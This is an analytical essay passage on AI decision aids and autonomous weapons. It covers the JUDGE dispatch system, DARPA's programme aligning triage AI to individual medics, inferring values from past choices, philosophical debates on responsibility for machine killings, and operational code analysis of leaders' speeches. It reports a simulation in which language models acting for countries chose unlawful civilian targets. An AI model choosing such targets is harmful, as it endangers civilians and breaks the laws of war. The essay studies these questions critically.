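If JUDGE uses the valuations of whichever officer is on duty, a company's chance of getting help depends on who that officer is. Miller and colleagues found this "uncomfortably subjective", though perhaps realistic. Averaging the valuations of many officers would be more consistent, but the average might match no officer's view, and none of them could explain it to a company that was refused help. The soldiers under attack have values too, and the design deliberately moves the judgement from them to people further from the fighting. Somebody has to decide who should have that authority before measuring anyone's values.

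JUDGE also scored highly partly because the researchers scored it on the same quantity it maximises, the expected total of an officer's valuations. The size of the gap is still informative, since the officers might already have been close to the maximum. But it doesn't show that JUDGE's dispatches were better. Suppose an officer values a target at 40 and sends four aircraft anyway, because headquarters has already refused that company twice. By the study's scoring he has wasted sorties, but he may have been acting on a concern for fairness that a number attached to a single target cannot express. JUDGE also adds up the values of separate targets, although destroying one of two bridges may achieve little unless the other is destroyed too.

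Miller and colleagues pointed out that the officers' own dispatches clearly beat first come, first served. They inferred that each officer was pursuing the same values in both runs, and that the computer was simply better at it. This plausibly explains much of the gap. They could easily have checked further by showing each officer both lists of dispatches and asking which he would stand by.

The researchers held that neither JUDGE nor any other command system could be externally validated. They would have liked to calculate each target's value from its contribution to winning the war, and said that such figures should replace the officers' judgements if anyone could produce them, but nobody knew how. Instead they proposed to test a system for coherence. If it ranks target A above B and B above C, it should rank A above C, and learning that a target is more valuable should never make an attack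 on it less likely. Coherence is worth having, but an officer can be coherent while giving civilian deaths no weight.

JUDGE's designers divided a command decision into thirteen steps. People would value the outcomes and estimate how strongly each piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Machines would combine these numbers and pick the action with the highest expected value. Goldfarb and Lindsay instead give forecasting to the machine and leave judgement to people. People supply the values in both schemes, but under JUDGE the computer makes the final choice.

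*Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making* (Fischer, Edwards and Kelly, 1978), a research review for the Defense Department, concluded that nobody could still say whether decision aids had improved actual decisions. This was hard to test because busy headquarters will not operate as experiments, good decisions sometimes turn out badly, and most decisions important enough to need help happen only once. The review also noted that decision theory assumes an actor with consistent beliefs and values, which is "obviously false" of complex organisations. Fischer, Edwards and Kelly nevertheless thought the theory could help an organisation reconcile its disagreements.

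### Fitting a machine to one person

In the Moment, a programme of the US military's research agency DARPA, starts from the premise that experts disagree, and fits a machine to one chosen person instead of looking for a consensus. Its first test case is combat triage, in which a medic with too little time and too few supplies decides whom to treat first. When DARPA (2022) launched the programme, it planned to spend two years on small units and another eighteen months on mass-casualty events. DARPA (2023) assigned some teams to measure how people decide, others to build algorithms that decide the same way, and the company CACI to test the result.

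The eventual aim is a machine that decides without a person approving each choice, which the programme calls "human-off-the-loop" (quoted in Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*). The method may be used outside medicine, though triage is very different from ordering a strike. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, who work on the programme, think it also applies to other military matters, including rules of engagement (2025, *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*).

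The programme describes a person by a few "decision-maker attributes". McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, use four:

| Attribute | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | Gives weight to whether patients are to blame for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | Favours patients from the medic's own unit |
| Personal safety | Puts the medic's own safety first when there is danger |
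| Search or stay | Looks for more casualties before finishing with those already found |

Other teams have used other lists. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced a set of triage scenarios with answers labelled high or low on an attribute. *ALIGN* (2025) names the six attributes in that set as protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. Someone has to choose the list, and the machine will not account for any value that isn't on it.

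In one scenario in *ALIGN*, an injured thief has worse wounds than the other patient. A language model that is not imitating a particular person treats the thief first because of his injuries. A medic who cares a great deal about moral desert might treat the other patient first, and so might a machine that copied her faithfully. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which medics treat wounded soldiers, so a machine that faithfully copied a medic who strongly favours her own unit could break the law.

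To measure an attribute, researchers give a medic a series of short scenarios in which the choice depends mainly on that attribute. Cohn and colleagues describe one with two casualties and five courses of action. A medic who wants to save as many lives as possible will favour the patient more likely to survive, while another may go to the one in greatest danger. The medic's answers form a distribution, because someone can lean strongly one way and still make exceptions. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 answers per scenario, but they used fewer and filled the gaps with a statistical smoothing method.

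The machine must then choose as the medic would. The simplest way is to instruct it. *DecisionFlow* (2025) prints the prompts that tell a language model to be, for example, highly averse to risk. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by Kitware, one of the companies building the algorithms, describes a more complex design. A language model scores each option on each attribute, and a separate statistical step, a regression, turns the scores into a recommendation. If the medic cares above all about saving the most lives and option B scores highest on that attribute, the recommendation should be B.

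In this design the medic's profile sets how much weight fairness gets, but the language model rates how fair each option is. A medic may think it fair to treat patients in order of arrival, while the model scores treatment by need as fairer. The machine would then give fairness the weight the medic gives it, but apply a different standard of what is fair.

### Whether medics would hand over the decision

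DARPA measures success largely by people's willingness to delegate. Turek, a DARPA official, told Defence Connect that triage professionals would review decisions without knowing whether they came from a person, an algorithm aligned to human attributes or a baseline algorithm with no knowledge of those attributes. The professionals would then say which decision-maker they would delegate to.

The early results were mixed. Cohn and colleagues tested 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics on two attributes, the number of lives saved and the survivors' quality of life. How closely a decision-maker matched a participant on either attribute did not significantly predict the participant's trust. The team then revised the scenarios and retrained the algorithms. In the next study, the match predicted trust and delegation for the number of lives but not reliably for quality of life. When the researchers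 rescored the same data with a new way of measuring attributes, the match predicted trust for both. Because they chose the new method after seeing the first analysis, it needs a fresh test before anyone relies on it.

Smith and colleagues ran a simpler experiment with 263 civilians who had no medical training. The odds of a participant giving an artificial decision-maker a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when it had made the same choice as the participant had in a similar case. Participants who saw no explanation of its choices tended to trust it less, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

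The latest published results, from McVay and colleagues, cover 64 military medical staff drawn from a group of mostly combat medics. Algorithms aligned to a target matched it better than baseline algorithms did on all four attributes. The attribute scores also predicted whom participants treated and evacuated in a freer virtual-reality exercise. People trusted a decision-maker more if it decided as they did, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so agreement accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between an aligned and a baseline algorithm, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

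In the study behind that last figure, participants were choosing between two algorithms, and someone who prefers the aligned one may still want to treat the casualties herself. The figure is therefore not strong support for delegation, even though it matches the 85% that Kitware gives as DARPA's target for the share of human decisions that people hand over to AI.

This approach also has some of JUDGE's circularity. A medic who trusts a machine because it chooses as she would is judging it by her own standard, including her mistakes. If she wrongly believes that a certain chest wound is hopeless, an aligned machine may pass over the same patients, and she will approve. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a sensible delegator should consider the accuracy of an agent's beliefs and the range of actions open to it, as well as its values. It also argues that trusting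 an agent with every kind of problem would require near-perfect alignment of values, which is rare in practice. The wounded also have a stake in the order of treatment, but nobody in these trials asked them which decision-maker they would prefer.

Testing has since spread to Britain. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 account from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025 but gives no results. Participants reviewed a "medic's" decisions and learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. To test favouritism towards people from a similar military background, the researchers made the patients' injuries comparable, which avoids the worst of the legal problem. In the United States, the second phase began in April 2025 and extended the work to cybersecurity, according to Kitware's *Ethical,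 Explainable AI in Action*.

### What past choices can reveal

JUDGE and In the Moment both need the cooperation of the person they measure, which a foreign leader is unlikely to give. Another approach is to try to infer a commander's values from records of past actions. Fischer and colleagues discuss a related early method called bootstrapping, which fits a regression formula to an expert's judgements and then uses the formula in the expert's place.

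The difficulty, as with the frigate Stark, is that a choice depends on beliefs as well as values, and the record shows only the choice. The warship captain's rule for firing can be rewritten to make this visible. A captain fires when p > W/(W + M), which is the same as p/(1 − p) > W/M. The left-hand side is the odds that the contact is hostile. By Bayes' theorem, those odds are the odds O that the captain gave before seeing the evidence, multiplied by L, which is how many times likelier the evidence is from a hostile contact than from a harmless one. So the captain fires when

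L × O > W/M.

Suppose an analyst knows L for every past contact and finds that a captain always fired when L was above 9 and never when it was below. At least two quite different kinds of captain could have produced this record.

| | First captain | Second captain |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before seeing evidence | Half of contacts are hostile (O = 1) | One contact in ten is hostile (O = 1/9) |
| Cost of wrongful strike relative to missed attack (W/M) | 9 | 1 |
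| Fires when L is above | 9 | 9 |
| Fires, after learning that half of contacts are hostile, when L is above | 9 | 1 |

More records of the same kind would not show which values each captain holds, because the two always make the same choice in those conditions. They may choose differently when circumstances change. If a reliable report shows that half of all contacts in the area are now hostile, a contact with L = 3 is 75% likely to be hostile. The first captain would hold fire and the second would shoot. A machine that had learned the second captain's values from the first captain's record would also shoot, although the first captain would not.

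Measuring beliefs separately would solve much of the problem. An analyst could ask people what they believe, or offer them bets, as Lanir and Kahneman did with their wheel of fortune. Researchers can also give everyone the same facts. In their later scenarios, Cohn and colleagues added a standard estimate of how severe each patient's injuries were to make the trade-off clearer. These scores also reduce the chance that two medics choose differently only because they disagree about who is likely to live. The results for lives saved improved after this change, but the team changed several other things at the same time. Old war records seldom show what a commander believed at the time, and she may have been following rules of engagement that reflected her superiors' values more than her own.

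Cohn and colleagues also assume that a person's underlying values stay fixed while behaviour adapts to circumstances. A medic might first treat the patients most likely to survive, then turn to the most critical ones once enough lives are safe. Cohn and colleagues would say the medic acted on the same value throughout. That may be true of this medic, but an analyst who can always explain a change in behaviour by a change in circumstances will find it hard to discover that he has the values wrong.

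People also make mistakes, so even perfect knowledge of their beliefs would not be enough to infer their values from their choices. The 17 officers in the JUDGE study had the kill probabilities and the same forecast of requests, yet their dispatches achieved only about half of the possible gain, as measured by their stated valuations. A program trained only on the dispatches could have treated the officers' poor arithmetic as part of their values. Training it only on the stated valuations would have left out any good reason an officer had for departing from them.

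## Moral arguments for and against keeping a human answerable for killing

Even if engineers overcame these difficulties and built a weapon that chose exactly as a good commander would, many philosophers would still object to using it if no person had to answer for the people it killed. Their four main reasons concern responsibility, moral judgement, the dignity of the dead and political authority. Only some of these reasons depend on machines making mistakes.

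### The responsibility gap

People usually blame someone for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, meaning she knew the relevant facts and was free to act differently. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody has this control over machines that keep learning after they leave the factory.

An ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do, so whoever switches it on can predict the result and answers for it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer answers for that. Matthias contrasts this with a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. The lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. It has changed its own settings since the manufacturer installed it, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. Learning by trial and error also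 makes some errors unavoidable, so the delay doesn't show that anyone built the lift badly.

Matthias's medical example is less convincing. A program looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made sure it would miss almost no cancers, which meant accepting more false alarms. Matthias thinks the programmer is not responsible for the false alarms if users know the program's limitations, because the programmer did the best he could. But somebody chose how many false alarms to accept for each cancer found, which is the same kind of choice as weighing W against M on a warship. The programmer can still explain why he accepted some false alarms, even though he could not have known which patients would get them.

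Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. He imagines a robot aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for a threat. Its software may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom anyone could try instead. His argument is roughly this:

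1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it typically causes.
2. If a weapon chooses its own targets, the candidates are its programmers, the officer who sent it and the weapon itself.
3. None of them can fairly bear that responsibility.
4. So armies may not use such weapons.

The first premise allows for accidents. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are nobody's fault, but objects to a weapon that regularly causes such deaths. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

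He defends the third premise by ruling out each candidate. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. And the more the weapon learns for itself, the less they control it, much as parents stop controlling grown-up children. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible if a shell goes astray, because he knew that shells sometimes do. Sparrow thinks this doesn't carry over to a weapon that really chooses its targets, since the officer's orders influence its choice without determining it. As for the weapon, it makes sense to blame something only if people could punish it, and punishment requires something that can suffer. A machine whose suffering moved people to pity would have the moral standing of a person, so an army would gain nothing, morally, by sending it to die in place of a soldier. (The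 Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the claim that nobody could punish a robot.)

### Commanders who accept a risk

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can act by themselves but are too young to answer for what they do. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the comparison counts against his argument. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, and Kony is plainly responsible for the killings those children committed. Giving a task to someone unfit for it is negligent even when the task itself is permissible, as when a parent lets a learner driver take the car out alone. Simpson and Müller conclude that officers and politicians are responsible for unjust killings by a weapon that is almost, but not quite, fit to make moral choices.

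This reply is strongest when the weapon is unreliable. If years of tests show that a weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, an officer who uses it is not obviously negligent, even though it will still kill some of the wrong people. Simpson and Müller accept this, and compare the weapon to a bridge. Engineers must build a bridge to a required standard, inspectors must check it, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If a bridge marked for five tons collapses because someone drives a seven-ton lorry over it, the driver is to blame. Perhaps nobody is to blame if it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, because the money needed to make it strong enough was better spent elsewhere.

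Public authorities would likewise set a standard of reliability that a weapon must meet. A weapon that met the standard, and was used only in the conditions it was built for, might still attack one civilian for every hundred fighters. Simpson and Müller think nobody is necessarily to blame for those deaths. Someone may still owe compensation, just as the maker of a malaria drug may owe something to the rare patient it causes to hallucinate.

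Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, says that a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if she gave a certain order and would not happen if she didn't. If she sends a drone to patrol a valley and attack legitimate targets, she controls whether people there are at risk of being bombed by it. She doesn't control whether it bombs a particular lorry, because in slightly different conditions it would have bombed another or none. Himmelreich compares this with a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer doesn't control which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

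Unlike the killer, the commander has good intentions, but she may still have something to answer for. Himmelreich gives the example of a mountain rescue leader who orders a risky rescue in which both the climber and a ranger die. The leader must explain why he took the risk, and perhaps apologise, even if he deserves no blame.

I think this defeats Sparrow's third premise in most cases, though it also changes what the commander is responsible for. Sparrow thinks that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were. The commander can tell them why she accepted a small risk that the drone would bomb people who were surrendering, but she can't give a reason for bombing these people. She also couldn't give a reason for killing the people hit by a stray shell, and few people conclude that artillery is therefore forbidden. A bigger difficulty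 is that she needs some idea of how large the risk is, and Himmelreich sets aside the question of what a commander knows. If software keeps changing in the field, old test results may no longer describe it, and the clearest complaint against her may be that she used a weapon she didn't understand.

Much also depends on whether the weapon chooses anything. Sparrow grants that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that may go astray, so his argument is mainly about later ones. Himmelreich treats such weapons as minimal agents, which can decide but cannot be responsible. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, say that machines only execute processes and do not decide or act. If they are right, responsibility lies with the people who start the process, and there is no reason to excuse the officer.

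Sparrow also considers each candidate separately, although they could share responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command solves the problem because it already distributes responsibility. A bad strike might result from a careless analyst, an official who rushed the purchase and a colonel who ignored the weapon's limits. Each can answer for their own part, whatever their legal liability. This is more realistic than looking for a single culprit, but Goldfarb and Lindsay worry that when everyone is responsible, no one is. If twenty people each made a small, forgivable mistake, the victims' relatives may find that nobody did anything bad enough to match the result.

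### Machines that may kill more lawfully

These replies still assume that having someone responsible is important. The roboticist Ronald Arkin is more concerned with how many people die. Soldiers commit war crimes out of fear, anger and revenge, which machines don't feel, and he thinks robots would only have to behave better than soldiers, not perfectly. As Simpson and Müller describe his position, armies may use robots if fewer people die. If human crews would wrongly kill 40 civilians in a campaign and robots 20, a general who insists on human crews so that someone can be blamed is sacrificing 20 people for that purpose.

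Simpson and Müller also think robots could be permissible, but they don't think the total number of deaths settles it, because a lower total can come from endangering some people for the benefit of others. They extend an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Each member of a population of 20 million has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying from some danger, so about 40 will die. A government could respond in several ways:

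| Policy | Risk under the policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Shift risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| Remove half the population from danger | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |

Shifting risk onto a minority saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before, and they could reasonably object. The last policy makes even the less fortunate half safer, so nobody could make that objection to it. Simpson and Müller think that using robots could be like the last policy. The country that owns the robots removes its own soldiers from danger, and civilians on the other side face less risk than they would from human soldiers.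 The weapons are permissible only if that is true and the remaining risk is as low as technology allows.

A lower error rate is not enough to pass this test. If pilots wrongly hit civilians in 4 of every 100 strikes and robots in 2, but the army launches 300 robot strikes where it would have launched 100 with pilots, wrongful strikes rise from 4 to 6. This is a serious possibility, because in the economists' model of a commander deciding whether to attack a town, a perfect forecast led her to attack twice as often. The errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people. If software tends to mistake armed shepherds for fighters, the average civilian may become safer while shepherds are in more danger, and the shepherds could object for the same reason as the minority in Lenman's example.

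It is still unclear whether real systems would pass. Simpson and Müller call this a deep and difficult question, on which Arkin is optimistic and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey is not. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated international crises in which language models acted for the countries involved. All three models tested chose some civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 per simulation, nearly four times Gemini 2.5's average of 0.90. These models are now old and were not adapted for military use. Drinkall also compared them with one another, not with officers, so the study doesn't show whether machines do worse than people. But Drinkall reasonably concludes from the differences between models that choosing one also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

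David Petraeus, a retired American general and former director of the CIA, took a middle position at a conference held by the Indian broadcaster NDTV in October 2026. He described a commander who sets strict criteria for a strike, such as 95% certainty about the target and no civilians, and trusts people to apply them. According to NDTV, he said that armies could also trust properly programmed machines with some of this work, and that machines might be better at parts of it. But he said, "You can never take human judgment out of this."

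A 95% threshold implies, by the formula for firing, that a wrongful strike is 19 times worse than a missed attack. In Petraeus's view, a machine might apply that threshold, but a person would still have to choose it. This is close to Goldfarb and Lindsay's division of labour. NDTV's account doesn't give his reasons for thinking that the person can never be removed, and greater accuracy in applying the criteria wouldn't be one.

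### Acting for the right reasons

Imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. His country is then invaded by a state where most people belong to that group, so he joins the army and kills as many enemy soldiers as he can, obeying every rule of war. Three philosophers, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, used this example in 2015 to argue that lawful killing can still be wrong because of the killer's motives. Their argument against autonomous weapons can be put like this:

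1. There is something wrong with killing a person, even a legitimate target, unless the killer acts for the reasons that justify it.
2. A machine cannot act for those reasons.
3. So there is something wrong with leaving the killing to a machine.

They claim only that this is a reason against such weapons, which other reasons could outweigh. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* replies that their argument and Sparrow's both rest on an incoherent assumption. The difficulty appears when we ask who the killer is. If the robot is a tool, like a shell, the killer is the officer who sends it, and she may have excellent reasons. If the robot is the killer because it really decides, it is hard to see why it couldn't also have reasons.

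A defender could point to guard dogs, which choose whom to bite without considering whether that person deserves it. But when a dog attacks someone, people judge the handler's reasons for releasing it. The officer's reasons may be general, for instance that there are enemy fighters in the valley, and not about any individual, but the same is true when an officer orders an artillery barrage.

Even if the first premise is right, good motives can't matter very much here. If a well-meaning crew would wrongly kill twice as many civilians as a robot, I doubt that the crew's better motives could justify sending them. The case for the robot is even stronger because some human crews will have bad motives.

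### Judgement that nobody can write down

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, so nobody can program it into a weapon. Wood and Rebera defend a similar view using Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom. An experienced officer sees what matters in a situation and responds to it, often without applying a rule. Machines lack this ability, so armies need people who have it to decide whether and how to use a machine.

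Wood and Rebera give the example of the "naked soldier", in which a sniper sees an enemy soldier bathing or enjoying the sunshine. The man is a legitimate target, and a system built to recognise legitimate targets would mark him as one. But many soldiers in this position have felt that they should not shoot. Wood and Rebera claim only that the sniper can notice a question that the system would miss, not that killing the man would be wrong.

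They argue that this ability can't be codified, partly because people would probably have coded it already if it could be. That is weak evidence, since people have often succeeded in programming things they previously could not. Machine learning systems can also do things, such as recognise faces, without anyone stating the rules. Wood and Rebera reply more convincingly that nobody can train a targeting system on every fact that might bear on a decision to kill. But people also meet situations for which nothing in their experience has prepared them, so the argument depends on whether people or machines handle new cases better.

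Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, writes in *We Shot the Wrong People* that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and that soldiers work out which from context and behaviour. He thinks machines cannot replace soldiers in close ground combat because the problem there is judgement, not data. However, working out whether the child is planting a bomb is prediction, and machines might become better at it than soldiers. The value judgement is how much danger a platoon should accept to avoid shooting a child who is only playing.

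Wood and Rebera accept some uses of autonomous weapons. They describe a commander's capacity for judgement as a resource that fatigue and overload use up. If an enemy opens a second front and she has too much to think about properly, she may do better to let a machine shoot down incoming missiles and save her attention for harder decisions. They say that by default she should avoid systems whose workings she can't see, and that she should limit where and for how long she uses them.

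They also hold that a machine can take over the functions of a human role but never the responsibility. This may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the claim about rules. An officer who could write down every rule she followed would be just as responsible for her decisions, and a machine that learned to notice everything a wise officer notices might still not be something anyone could sensibly blame.

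### The dignity of the people killed

On this view, an enemy soldier is a person and is entitled to have his death decided by someone who can understand what it means to kill him. Software cannot understand this, so it treats him as an object even when it correctly identifies him as a legitimate target. Ramos similarly objects that a computer only compares arrays of pixels with learned patterns and does not see a child. Sparrow connects dignity with responsibility. He thinks the least an army owes its enemies is for someone to accept responsibility for killing them, and that an army that fails to do this treats them "like vermin".

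A gunner who shells a trench from twenty kilometres away doesn't see the men in it or consider their deaths individually. He can understand what he is doing, but so can an officer who sends a robot to kill. Those who object to the robot on grounds of dignity must therefore either object to much of modern artillery as well or explain why the officer's understanding doesn't count.

A villager who would have a 2% chance of being killed if the army sent human soldiers, and a 1% chance if it sent robots, would probably choose the robots. Someone who thinks killing by machine is degrading can answer that people sometimes choose degrading treatment because the alternatives are worse, and that it remains degrading. I find this hard to dismiss completely. Societies have many shared ideas about what is degrading, such as certain ways of treating corpses, and people may come to see killing by machine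 in the same way. But such attitudes can change, and it seems wrong to let people die for the sake of one. Sparrow himself, in the later *Robots and respect* (2016), takes seriously the ethical case for autonomous targeting in at least some circumstances.

The relatives' claim to an explanation is easier to defend. It requires a person who had reasons for using the weapon and can later be made to give them, even if no one thought about the victim at the moment of the attack.

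### Answering to the people one acts for

The political argument is about who has the right to decide:

1. A government that uses force risks its own citizens' lives, and takes other people's, in its citizens' name.
2. It may do this only if those who decide must explain themselves to the citizens, who can remove them.
3. A machine does not stand behind an explanation, and it loses nothing when someone switches it off.
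4. So the decision must rest with people whom citizens can remove, directly or through their representatives.

This argument doesn't depend on any theory about whether machines have reasons or can suffer. Its weakness is that it may require less human involvement than its supporters want. Citizens can't vote out a general, but they can vote out the government that appointed him. Similarly, a parliament could authorise a machine to choose targets and dismiss the defence minister if the results were bad. So the argument supports putting someone who can be dismissed above the machine, but not necessarily someone who approves every strike.

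A supporter could reply that a minister can explain a general's decision because the general has explained it to her. If the decision came from opaque software, she may be able to say only that the software has worked well in the past. That might be enough for a system that intercepts missiles, but not for a war, because citizens are entitled to know what a war is for, and they can't learn that from being told that a computer recommended it.

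*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that a person could agree in advance to answer for whatever a machine does, in return for the prestige of high office. This seems wrong as a way of finding someone to blame, because nobody can become guilty of something merely by signing an agreement. It makes more sense as a form of accountability. Ministers sometimes resign over departmental mistakes they didn't make, and voters may find this arrangement useful because it gives ministers a strong reason to prevent such mistakes.

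Accountability to voters also protects citizens better than foreigners. Iranians who lost relatives on Flight 655 could not vote out the American administration that had sent the Vincennes to the Gulf. Even if a government is perfectly accountable, its voters might care very little about deaths abroad. Simpson and Müller's condition that a new weapon must reduce the risk to civilians may be more useful to foreign victims than elections in which they cannot vote.

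### Guilt, and gaps that may be welcome

The political philosopher Michael Walzer, whom Himmelreich quotes on the need for responsible people in war, thought that a good leader may sometimes have to do wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands. Suppose a defence minister learns that enemy tanks will cross a bridge within minutes and destroy a city. Three hundred refugees are still on the bridge, and she orders the air force to bomb it. Even if she made the right choice, on Walzer's view she has wronged the refugees and should bear the guilt.

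Simpson and Müller use Judith Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. The minister infringed the refugees' rights, because they had a claim not to be killed, but she did not violate those rights, because the order was the one she ought to give. In Walzer's view, she still has something to feel guilty about. A machine could compare 300 deaths with the destruction of a city and recommend the same order, but it couldn't feel guilty.

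A utilitarian might ask what good the guilt does, since it doesn't help the refugees. One answer is that a leader who expects to feel guilty will look harder for alternatives before deciding that a wrong is necessary. This is plausible, though some leaders learn to live with such decisions easily. Another answer is that the refugees' families are owed an apology, and an apology from someone who feels no guilt isn't worth much.

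The philosopher John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. When every option is terrible, it may be unfair to blame whoever had to choose, and the burden of choosing can do great psychological harm. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare people that burden. Himmelreich also hesitates to call gaps bad in themselves, though he notes Danaher's earlier point that they frustrate people's desire to see a wrongdoer punished.

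Danaher's view seems most attractive when someone faces a tragic choice through no fault of her own, such as a medic who can save only three of six casualties. It seems much less attractive for a minister deciding on war, who may have helped create the situation that left her with only terrible options. If a machine relieves her of the guilt, she has less reason to avoid creating another such situation.

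### Advice, and machines that stop making mistakes

Most of these arguments are about weapons that fire by themselves, whereas systems such as Maven leave a person to approve the attack. Sparrow noticed that responsibility can be unclear even then. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer combines radar and other data into moving icons that mark each object as friend or foe. If the icons are wrong and the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft, it isn't obvious that the pilot is responsible. Drinkall mentions a similar concern, that it becomes hard to see who is responsible when people and AI work as a team.

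Officers already rely on reports they can't check. In August 2009, Ramos's platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains when radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement and his machine-gunners confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and the shots wounded two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He now thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped.

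If Ramos could take responsibility after relying on his snipers, a pilot can presumably do so after relying on icons. But Ramos could ask the snipers what they had seen, and a careless sniper would have to answer for his report. Software can't take on the sniper's share of responsibility, so someone else must, perhaps the officers who approved the software for use. An advisory system therefore creates a smaller problem than Sparrow's robot, but armies still have to decide who will answer for its advice.

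The other arguments apply to advice in different degrees:

| Argument | Does it apply to advice? | Would it survive perfect target recognition? |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasons | Only if the person approves without having reasons of her own | Yes |
| Uncodifiable judgement | Yes, if she cannot see what the software left out | Yes, unless machines also learned what else matters |
| Dignity | Hardly, if she understands what she is approving | Yes |
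| Political authority | Yes, if a leader cannot give reasons of his own | Yes |

How often people approve advice without thinking is a question for research on human oversight, but what they see on the screen affects whether they can catch a mistake. Wood and Rebera imagine security staff whose software flags an unarmed man as a threat. Someone watches the video, sees that he has no weapon, and nothing happens to him. If the same software controlled a weapon, it might kill him. He might also be killed if the staff received only a list of names or coordinates, because they would have no chance to notice the mistake.

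Perfect target recognition would prevent mistakes like this one and remove much of Ramos's objection to autonomous weapons in close combat. It would not answer Sparrow's objection, because the robot in Sparrow's example correctly identified the soldiers as surrendering. If a weapon also always complied with the laws of war, there would be no war crimes for anyone to answer for. Sparrow would still want someone to bear responsibility for the lawful deaths, but that demand would be less urgent, and keeping human crews who sometimes shot prisoners would be harder to justify.

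Better recognition also wouldn't help a sniper decide whether to shoot the bathing soldier, since the sniper already knows the man is an enemy. Engineers could train a machine to hold fire in such cases, but they would first have to decide whether holding fire was right. If the spared man goes back to his unit and kills someone the next day, the engineers should have to explain that decision too.

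## How well leaders' values and choices can be predicted

Anyone who has to answer for using force relies partly on a forecast of how the enemy's leader will respond. Medics in DARPA's In the Moment programme answered questions so that researchers could measure their values, but an enemy leader won't do that, so analysts have to model him from his speeches, his past actions and what spies can find out. The main methods capture a leader's beliefs and habits more directly than his values, and researchers have mostly tested these methods against actions the leader had already taken.

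### Counting verbs in speeches

Operational code analysis infers what leaders believe about politics from the verbs they use. Nathan Leites introduced the idea in a 1951 study of the Soviet Politburo. Alexander George later organized it into ten questions, such as whether politics is essentially harmony or conflict, and how much control anyone has over history.

Walker, Schafer and Young (1999), in *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World*, describe how coders answer these questions from a text. For each verb, a coder notes whether the subject is the speaker's own side or someone else, and then scores the verb:

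| Score | Category |
|---|---|
| +3 | Reward |
| +2 | Promise |
| +1 | Appeal or support |
| −1 | Oppose or resist |
| −2 | Threaten |
| −3 | Punish |

In the invented sentence "The generals have threatened our allies, and we will send our allies aid," the first verb describes someone else's action and scores −2. The second describes an action by the speaker's side and scores +2 because it is a promise of aid. "We have sent our allies aid" would score +3.

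Researchers then use these scores to estimate the leader's beliefs. To measure how friendly a leader thinks the world is, they take the share of verbs about others that are cooperative and subtract the share that are hostile. If 14 of 20 such verbs are cooperative and 6 are hostile, the result is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, on a scale from −1 to +1. They measure belief in control as the share of all coded verbs that have the speaker's own side as their subject. A president who keeps listing what "we" have achieved therefore scores high on belief in control, although he may be listing achievements only to win re-election.

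Walker and colleagues coded random samples of 12 speeches by George H. W. Bush and 8 by Bill Clinton. Both presidents saw a fairly friendly world (+0.42 for Bush and +0.32 for Clinton), and only three of the 16 scores differed significantly. Clinton spoke more of rewards, while Bush spoke more of promises and switched less between words and deeds. These three differences overlap a good deal, because promises count as words and rewards as deeds.

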